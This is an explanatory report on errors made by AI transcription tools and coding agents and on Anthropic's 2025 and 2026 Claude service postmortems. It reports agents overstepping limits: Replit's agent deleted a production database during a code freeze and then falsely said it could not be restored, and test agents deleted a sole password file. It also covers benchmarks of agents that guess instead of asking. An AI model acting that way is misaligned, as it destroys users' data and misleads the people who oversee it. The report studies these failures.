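Police officers use similar software called Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, to draft reports from body-camera audio. In Heber City, Utah, it produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, because it treated dialogue from a film playing in the background as part of the incident. The officer caught the mistake.

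This is the same kind of failure as in the orthopaedic office, where background words ended up in patients' notes. The film made it easy to spot. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a threat or a weapon, which would have looked normal in a police report.

Court transcripts can also attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker. In July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals complained about the transcript in *Williams v. State*, a criminal appeal. The opinion, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes in *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript*, lists typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections, as well as incorrect names of witnesses and lawyers. The transcript attributed an objection, presumably by the defendant, to the bailiff, and the prosecution's closing argument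 to the trial court.

The judges suspected generative AI because of the types of error, but they did not establish that anyone had used it. A careless typist can also mix up speakers. An Indiana court reporter has to certify that a transcript is correct, but this one reached the appeal judges with these errors. The judges wrote that the errors had complicated their review without seriously impeding it, and reminded users of AI to proofread. They had identified similar errors in another case, *Orr v. State*, four months earlier.

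### How many errors reviewers catch

All these systems rely on a person to find the mistakes, and some evidence suggests that careful review works well. *For the record* cites a study of notes made with speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the emergency department study, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false details, and the least experienced physician left them in.

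Both results come from studies, where people may read more carefully than they would on a busy day. The first result also concerns speech recognition rather than AI summaries, and *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to spot. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 paper about trainee doctors, concludes that published research doesn't show whether clinicians catch errors in AI notes, or even whether they review the notes.

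Even good reviewers would miss some errors. If a doctor sees 30 patients a day and 31.3% of the draft notes contain an error, as in the test by Fox and colleagues, about nine drafts a day would need correcting. If review left about 12% of those uncorrected, as in the speech recognition study, roughly one a day would still contain an error. This only illustrates the scale, because the two percentages come from different kinds of notes and different definitions of error.

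Clinicians may also flag errors in far fewer notes than an automated check does. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2%. These rates alone don't show whether the clinicians missed real errors or the software flagged harmless ones.

Another reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

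| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists still had the image and could have relied on it. A doctor reviewing a note often has only memory to compare it with, which should make the task harder. However, reading an X-ray differs from checking a note about a conversation the doctor took part in. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea that fluent text worsens automation bias as plausible but untested.

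### Why plausible errors survive

Readers can catch an absurd error using what they already know. Anyone would reject a report that an officer became a frog, and any cardiologist would notice "plant care" in a list of drugs. A plausible error such as "continue their Prozac" is harder to catch, because the reader has to remember the consultation or check the transcript. After 30 consultations, a doctor may not remember which patient was taking what. Omissions are harder still to catch, because the note contains no wrong sentence to question.

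Language models are also likely to make errors that fit what readers expect. A model fills gaps with whatever usually appears in such notes, and a doctor who skims the note expects much the same. Consultations about a rash normally include an examination, so an examination section looks right even when the consultation was by telephone. Human review is more independent of the original error than the Echo's spoken confirmation was, but less so when the reader judges a note by whether it sounds normal.

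This also affects which cases become public. People notice a frog and tell others, while a wrong but ordinary drug name can stay in a record for years. The known cases therefore probably make reviewers look more effective than they are.

Reviewers do better when they can compare the note with another source. The patient was in the room, so they can often tell that an examination never took place or that a drug is unfamiliar, but they won't always notice that the word "null" is missing from a test result. Software can compare a note with other records. Fox and colleagues cite work by Chung and colleagues (2026) in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. That method examines only statements in the summary, so it can't be expected to find a diagnosis that the scribe left out.

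## Agents that misread a written instruction

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and change files. It can receive the user's exact words and still act on a meaning the user did not intend.

Suppose a user types "delete all files not tagged keep or modified today" about a folder of 100 files. Twenty files are tagged "keep", ten were modified today, and five of those ten are also tagged "keep". The word "not" can apply to everything after it or only to "tagged keep".

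| Reading | What the agent deletes | Number of files |
|---|---|---|
| Not (tagged keep or modified today) | Files that are neither tagged nor from today | 100 − (20 + 10 − 5) = 75 |
| (Not tagged keep) or (modified today) | All untagged files, plus the tagged ones from today | 80 + 5 = 85 |

The readings differ only on the ten files from today. Most people would choose the first, because a user is unlikely to protect old files and throw away the day's work. But a word-for-word translation into code produces the second. In Python, "not" applies before "or", so the condition `not tagged_keep or modified_today` selects 85 files, including five that the user had marked to keep.

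In a third reading, "modified today" is the name of another tag. If no file has that tag, the agent deletes the 80 files without the "keep" tag.

A test could easily miss the problem, because all three readings delete the same files in a folder where every file is at least a day old. An agent that prefers the second reading therefore has a defect that stays hidden until the folder contains a file modified on the day of the request.

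### Google's Antigravity and a user's drive

In late 2025 a user known as Tassos M reported that Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, had erased his D: drive. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes him as a photographer from Greece, not a developer. Futurism, drawing on his video, reports that he was building an app and wanted to restart its server. The agent replied that this required deleting the cache, a store of temporary files.

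According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent then ran the command `rmdir /s /q d:\`. In Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The command should have ended with the path to the project's cache folder, but it ended with `d:\`, which is the whole drive. The command also bypasses the Recycle Bin. Tassos could not recover the files, although he had copies of most of them on another drive.

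TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a request to clear the cache. Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, because no ordinary reading of that request covers a whole drive. The command the agent ran suggests a technical error, in which it chose a suitable action but applied it to the wrong location. The cause is unknown, but the model may have written the wrong location, or other software may have cut a correct one short. Google told The Register that it was investigating, in a reply quoted in Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache*.

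When Tassos asked the agent whether he had given permission, it replied, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." The language model generated this reply from a conversation in which Tassos had just complained about the loss. Because the reply is not a log of what went wrong, it does not settle the question.

Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking first. In a report collected by the AI Incident Database, he accepts part of the responsibility but assigns the rest to the tool's creator for not guarding against obviously dangerous commands. A later post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, makes the unconfirmed claim that Antigravity wiped a C: drive on 21 July 2026.

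### Replit's agent and a production database

The instructions were much clearer in a case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted his live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

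SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Neither that directive nor a code freeze can be read as allowing an agent to delete a database without asking. The agent either disregarded the instructions or no longer had them in its context.

A language model can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. In a long session, the surrounding software may shorten or drop earlier messages. The model may therefore have had no freeze instruction to follow, or it may have issued a forbidden command with the instruction still in its context, which would be a different fault. The screenshots slightly favour the second explanation because the agent could repeat the directive afterwards, but Lemkin's complaints may have put it back into the conversation.

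Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Fortune (2025) reports that the company responded by separating development databases from production ones and building a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code. Lemkin's freeze had apparently been only a written request, with no technical barrier to enforce it. NDTV quotes Masad promising a postmortem to determine exactly what happened, but Replit does not seem to have published one.

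The agent falsely told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. In a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had worked. That is a good reason to also distrust the agent's explanation for the deletion, which Tom's Hardware reported as having "panicked instead of thinking".

A third case comes closer to a misunderstanding. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides a system for car-rental businesses. The user reportedly meant the agent to work only in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, but according to Ji and colleagues, the instruction did not enforce that limit.

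### Whether agents notice a gap

Incidents like these can't show how often agents misread instructions, but controlled experiments can measure it. In an early experiment, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), Liu, Wu and colleagues collected 1,645 ambiguous examples and asked language models to spell out the possible meanings. Human raters accepted GPT-4's interpretations 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies test how models act on incomplete instructions rather than how they explain ambiguous sentences.

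*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real software issues, such as bug reports, that were complete enough for an expert to solve. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each, leaving out details such as code and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and could use the full text to answer questions.

The researchers tested whether agents notice missing information by randomly giving them complete or shortened issues. Some prompts allowed questions, while others stressed that questions were critical to success. The table shows the share of shortened issues on which the agent failed to ask and the share of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

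| Model | Failed to ask, questions allowed | Failed to ask, questions stressed | Asked needlessly, questions allowed | Asked needlessly, questions stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

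Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the prompt stressed asking questions. Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked. When the prompt did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

When the agents had to ask questions and received answers, every model solved significantly more of the shortened issues. The largest gain was 74%, which would take an agent from 100 solved issues to 174. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, while Llama reached 54% of its own.

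The quality of the questions mattered as well. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things they could not learn from the code. Qwen asked roughly six and got a similar amount of information. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned little.

These gains may be smaller in practice, because the simulated user was always available and willing to answer, and the shortened issues omitted more detail than real people's vague requests usually do.

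### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models also have trouble deciding when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds three to five obstacles to each of 300 software and database tasks, in the form of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague who had the answers. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

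| Model | Database, all information given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The fall is steep partly because Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that models could usually solve with full information but almost never without asking, and because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four independent obstacles would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts (0.6⁴).

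Most of the gaps in the instructions became visible only after work had begun, so asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The agents were told to question a simulated client before they began, so the results do not show whether they would have asked unprompted. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 63%.

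The researchers tested how much the client's answers helped two smaller models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% with the full requirements in writing. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39%, and 71% under the same conditions. For both models, asking questions closed more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

The agents did not always understand the client's answers, either. When Li and colleagues quizzed them about what the client wanted, the agents gave wrong or empty answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially missing requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

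An agent also can't learn something by asking the user if the user doesn't know it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent could find out by reading the records.

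In an analysis of 100 real coding sessions, 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and an agent could have inferred 52% of them from the project itself.

They then built 64 tasks with gaps of the first kind. With complete instructions, eight leading models solved between 60.9% and 82.8% of the tasks. With partial instructions, their success rates on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. In 21 of 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent never fixed the problem, even though it had run a check that displayed it.

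### Vague requests and destructive commands

Misreading a request to delete something can destroy data, whereas missing a requirement in new software usually means more work. Ji and colleagues studied 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches and rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. They tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, mostly with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could run commands without a person's approval.

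The agents changed the wrong thing, or changed more than necessary, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

Unclear targets caused the most errors. When the instruction named one exact target, 67.9% of the actions were correct and went no further than they should. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", 8.6% were correct and 75.1% affected a wrong target. The test accepts only one target per task, so some of these wrong choices may have been reasonable guesses, but they would still have deleted something the user wanted.

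Qu and colleagues studied a related failure, in which the agent does what the user asked and then goes further. In one of their scenarios, a user asks four agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but one, called `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it.

In matched scenarios, the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the prompt left this out. Tests whose prompts state every limit may therefore make an agent look safer than it is with ordinary users, who rarely say what is off limits.

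How often Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped also depended on which agent product it ran in, ranging from 1.1% to 27.7% of runs. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Ji and colleagues found that the software also affected how often a model asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier, though they did not test this.

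### Why agents guess

If an instruction leaves out a folder name, a language model can generate a plausible name as easily as a question about which folder to use. Training influences which it is more likely to generate. Filling in a name is similar to a speech recogniser filling a noisy gap with a common word.

Most tests of coding agents reward finished tasks. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that asks first to be sure. In many tests nobody can answer, so asking scores worse than guessing. If a missing setting has four equally plausible values, an agent that picks one passes a quarter of the time, while one that stops to ask always fails. Developers who train a model on the same kind of score teach it to guess.

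This explanation has some experimental support. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions that resolved obstacles. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement on one type of task carried over to the other. So the reluctance to ask is at least partly a product of training. *CONTRA* (2026) shows that changes outside the model can help too. Its procedure searches widely for possible questions and keeps only the important ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it chose questions better than agents that decided for themselves whether to ask.

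Another reason is that users find constant interruptions tiresome. Trinh and colleagues note that using an agent that asks 50 questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic gave "approval fatigue" as a reason for building a mode with fewer requests. This suggests that people stop reading questions that come too often. It is only indirect evidence that they dislike clarifying questions, since asking for permission differs from asking what an instruction means.

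### When guessing is reasonable

Guessing is often the better choice when a mistake is easy to undo. If a user asks for a button on a web page and doesn't mention the colour, an agent can pick blue, and the user can change it in seconds. Many people find it easier to correct a draft than to describe what they want in advance. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so a bad edit in a project folder seldom does lasting damage. Ji and colleagues accept full autonomy for contained tasks like these, but recommend human approval for changes to shared live systems.

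Asking questions also takes time. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps per issue when it asked questions and 65 when it didn't, though it solved more issues when it asked. A good guess based on the project's files can be better than an answer from a user who doesn't know about the double payments.

Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do. An agent that misreads "delete all files not tagged keep or modified today" causes a minor nuisance if it moves 85 files to the Recycle Bin. If it deletes them with the command from the Antigravity case, they may be impossible to recover.

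The agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained, low-impact setting, and almost as often (64.0%) when it described a shared or live system where a mistake would be permanent.

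## Faults in the Claude service in 2025 and 2026

A language model can fail a user whose instructions were clear, because faults can occur in the software that carries requests to the model and answers back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had two long runs of such failures. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users began to complain that Claude had become worse. Each time, Anthropic traced the complaints weeks later to the software around the models.

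*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults on the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 23 April 2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders can't inspect its servers or internal tests to check them.

Anthropic also revised its explanation in 2025 as it learned more. It first attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers in late August to a single software update, in a notice reproduced in the developer Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. On 9 September, its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs with different dates. Its postmortem of 17 September listed three.

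### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It wants users to get equally good answers from all three, so its engineers have to check every change on each platform. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether this flexibility was worth the slower development.

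The earliest of the three faults was in the routing software, which picks a server for each request. Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. From 5 August, the routing software misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, sending short requests to the servers meant for long ones. The answers to these requests were worse, though Anthropic doesn't explain why.

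On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none gets too many. The change sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share. The change would have been harmless if the routing had been correct.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low misrouting rate can affect that many people because a coding agent sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 50 requests would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted.

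The requests were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has answered a user, later messages in the exchange tend to go to the same server. Suppose 100 users send 50 requests each, and 40 of the 5,000 go to the wrong server. If each request were routed independently, about 33 users would get one or two bad answers each. Sticky routing could instead give one user nearly all 40, while most of the others would get none.

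Claude requests were misrouted far less often on other companies' clouds. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic began deploying corrected routing on 4 September and finished on its own platform on 16 September and on Bedrock on 18 September.

### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. As a result, a feature meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

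The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Software can easily recognise Thai script in an English answer, but this check would not catch a fault that inserted an ordinary English word in the wrong place.

### A compiler bug behind a workaround

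The third fault produced errors of this less visible kind. Like Whisper's decoder, a Claude model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate sampling code then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the code should always pick the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it uses top-p sampling, which selects tokens from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, then draws one of them at random.

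In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes went missing on TPUs when the temperature was zero. They wrote a workaround for that case, and later traced the problem to different parts of the calculation using numbers of different precision.

Claude's models compute token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor is built for fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, has default settings that allow it to run some operations in fp32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should use identical numbers may use slightly different ones.

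An example with invented numbers shows how a token can disappear. Claude has to continue "The cat sat on the", and the probabilities are 0.4012 for "mat", 0.4008 for "sofa" and 0.06 for "roof". Near 0.4, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/512 (about 0.002) apart, so "mat" and "sofa" both round to 205/512, or about 0.4004. Two chips share the work, and ties go to whichever word comes first in the vocabulary, here "sofa".

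| Chip | Format | "mat" | "sofa" | Word in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds "mat" | bf16 | 0.4004 | 0.4004 | "sofa", on the tie rule |
| Holds "sofa" | fp32 | 0.4012 | 0.4008 | "mat" |

Each chip passes on its word only if that word is in first place. The first chip drops "mat" because "mat" lost the tie, and the second drops "sofa" because "sofa" came second, so the output is "The cat sat on the roof". The real calculation is more complicated and is spread over tens of chips, but Anthropic likewise reports that the operations disagreed about which token was most probable and that the most probable token sometimes dropped out. The wrong sentence is good English, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a fault.

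By August 2025 the engineers understood the precision problem. They rewrote the sampling code to fix it and deleted the December workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. Anthropic's postmortem gives both 25 August and 26 August as the date of this release.

The rewrite exposed a different bug, in the XLA compiler. The sampling code used approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the k most probable tokens without sorting the whole vocabulary at every step. The approximation may get some of the least probable candidates wrong, which should hardly matter because the model seldom picks them. But the compiler bug sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, which could omit even the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

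This bug had been present all along, but the workaround of December 2024, written for another purpose, happened to prevent its effects. While the workaround was in place, tests of the sampling code could pass whether or not approximate top-k worked. Engineers normally delete a patch after fixing the underlying problem, because old patches make code harder to understand, but in this case they wrongly assumed that the patch had only one effect.

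The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Such bugs are called Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg, the physicist associated with the idea that observing something can disturb it.

Anthropic confirmed the bug's effects only in Haiku 3.5, its small, fast model, and rolled the change back there on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so engineers rolled it back for that model on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. They then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which they found ran much faster than it once had, and moved more of the calculation to fp32. They also worked with the XLA team on a fix for the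 compiler.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the program that sends a user's requests and files to the model and carries out the model's commands. Anthropic reports that the faults also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

Recent Claude models write out reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. Some users then waited so long for a reply that the program seemed to have frozen.

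In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. On 4 March the company made it Claude Code's default. It announced the change in a dialog box and in the release notes, where it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (copied in NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*). Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium.

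Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and now calls the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". Some subscribers apparently waited longer. The changelog cited for 7 April by VentureBeat, a technology news site, lists the change for business plans, API customers and users of other companies' clouds. The same change appears for the Pro and Max plans in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic had declared all three problems resolved in the previous version, on 20 April.

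The second change concerned the conversation history. Claude Code sends the model the whole history with each request, including earlier reasoning, because the model retains nothing between requests. Processing a long history again for each request would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic's servers keep a partly processed copy, called a prompt cache. They discard it after a period of inactivity, so the next message is a cache miss and the servers have to process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case given by Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team: a user who returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens can use a significant part of a usage allowance on one message.

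On 26 March Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning from the history once, then return to sending everything. Because of a bug, it kept deleting old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block each time.

Suppose Claude is renaming a function in 12 files. It works out that a customer's program uses the old name in file 7, so it leaves that file alone. A few turns later, the history still shows 11 edited files and one unedited file, but the reason is gone. Claude may now treat file 7 as an oversight and change it. Users described this sort of behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. If someone sent a message while Claude was mid-step, even the reasoning for that step disappeared.

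The bug also made sessions use more computation. The servers can reuse a cached history only as far as it matches the new request, and each deletion broke the match. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. A change to the limits probably contributed too. VentureBeat reports that on the same day, 26 March, Anthropic announced that weekday users would reach their session limits faster at peak hours, and that it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they had not hit before. Engineers fixed the caching bug on 10 April.

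The third change added a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions that Claude Code gives the model before the user's messages. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, so the company told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps where it runs a command or reads a file) and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

Weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed one line of the prompt at a time and measured the difference with a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers removed the instruction on 20 April.

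Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how it calculated the 3%. A 3% drop from a score of 70% could mean a new score of 67% or 67.9%. When a team runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same result, and removing one line was an easy precaution in any case.

### Bugs and bad decisions

Only one of the three changes in 2026 was a bug in the ordinary sense.

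| Change | Did the software do what Anthropic intended? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Yes | Anthropic expected slightly worse results and misjudged how much users would mind |
| Deletion of old reasoning | No | A coding mistake repeated the deletion at every turn |
| Length limit | Yes | Anthropic did not expect the limit to harm the quality of code |

Under the categories in Yampolskiy's table, the effort setting and the length limit were both design mistakes. The company had found the drawback of lower effort in tests before release, so better tests might not have changed that decision. Better tests could have changed the decision on the length limit, because the company had not found its drawback before release.

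The caching change was questionable even without the bug, because Claude would still have lost its earlier reasoning whenever a user returned after an hour. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that Anthropic either accepted poorer work in those sessions in exchange for faster replies, or wanted to save money and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic gives both motives to some extent. It mentions only speed in its summary, but in its longer explanation it also mentions the cost to users of resuming a session.

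All three faults of 2025 were errors in the software or its settings. The load-balancing change was deliberate, but nobody intended its effect on routing.

### Why reviews and tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs evaluations, has engineers try the new version, and gives it to a small group of users. In 2025 the evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a line of code, Claude can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. The task then counts as a success, although the user waited longer and paid for the extra work.

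Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Claude normally completes 80% of the tasks in an evaluation. A fault then interferes with one task in ten, and Claude recovers nine times out of ten. The success rate on the affected tasks falls to 72%, and the overall rate falls to 79.2%. The fault has visibly disrupted a tenth of the tasks, but the score has changed by less than it would vary by chance in a test of a few hundred tasks.

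Other faults appeared only under conditions that the tests seldom created. The caching bug got past code reviews by people and by software, unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and end-to-end tests, which run the whole product through a task. It was triggered when a session had been idle for over an hour. A test suite meant to finish in minutes is unlikely to include such a delay unless someone thinks to simulate it.

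Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case" (a rare combination of conditions), are common for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer, after closing dozens more a few days earlier. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A user with these habits would have encountered the bug often.

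Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in their own work, which should have exposed the bug, but many of them used a version for testing new features, and an internal message-handling experiment made the bug hard to reproduce. In the public version, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested that version often saw nothing wrong. This was the second time in eight months that one piece of software had hidden a defect in another.

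Reviewers also saw too little of the code. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the history, the API and the reasoning feature. Anthropic later gave its automated review tool the faulty change along with the related code. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew the change contained a mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code.

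Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation after complaints arrived. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept the engineers from reading many of the faulty answers they were trying to reproduce. The conversations that users did submit were therefore valuable. In April 2026 Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to a user who had submitted five conversations. He had read them all and could identify the turns in which Claude had invented facts.

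The overlap between the faults made the complaints hard to interpret. In 2025, a Sonnet 4 user might get poor answers all day while a colleague on Bedrock got good ones and a third person saw Thai characters. In 2026, the three changes affected different users at different times. In both years, the early reports looked to Anthropic like normal variation in feedback. There are always some complaints that a model has become worse, and Willison noted in 2025 that they often turn out to be unfounded. When reports increased sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not at first connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

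### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and promised three improvements. Events the following spring were an early test of these improvements.

| Promise in September 2025 | What happened in March and April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that separate working versions from broken ones more reliably | Evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and missed the effect of the length limit before release |
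| Continuous evaluations on the systems that serve users | Anthropic quickly established that the API was sound, but the faults were in Claude Code |
| Faster tools for investigating user feedback | The caching bug took more than a week to trace, and users' reports were still what led engineers to the faults |

The second row is partly in Anthropic's favour. The company needed weeks to find faults on its servers in 2025, but in 2026 it could rule the servers out immediately, and it reports no return of stray characters, wrong routing or missing tokens. The new evaluations may have helped, although Anthropic does not claim this. They could not have caught a bug that was in a separate program and appeared only after an hour's pause.

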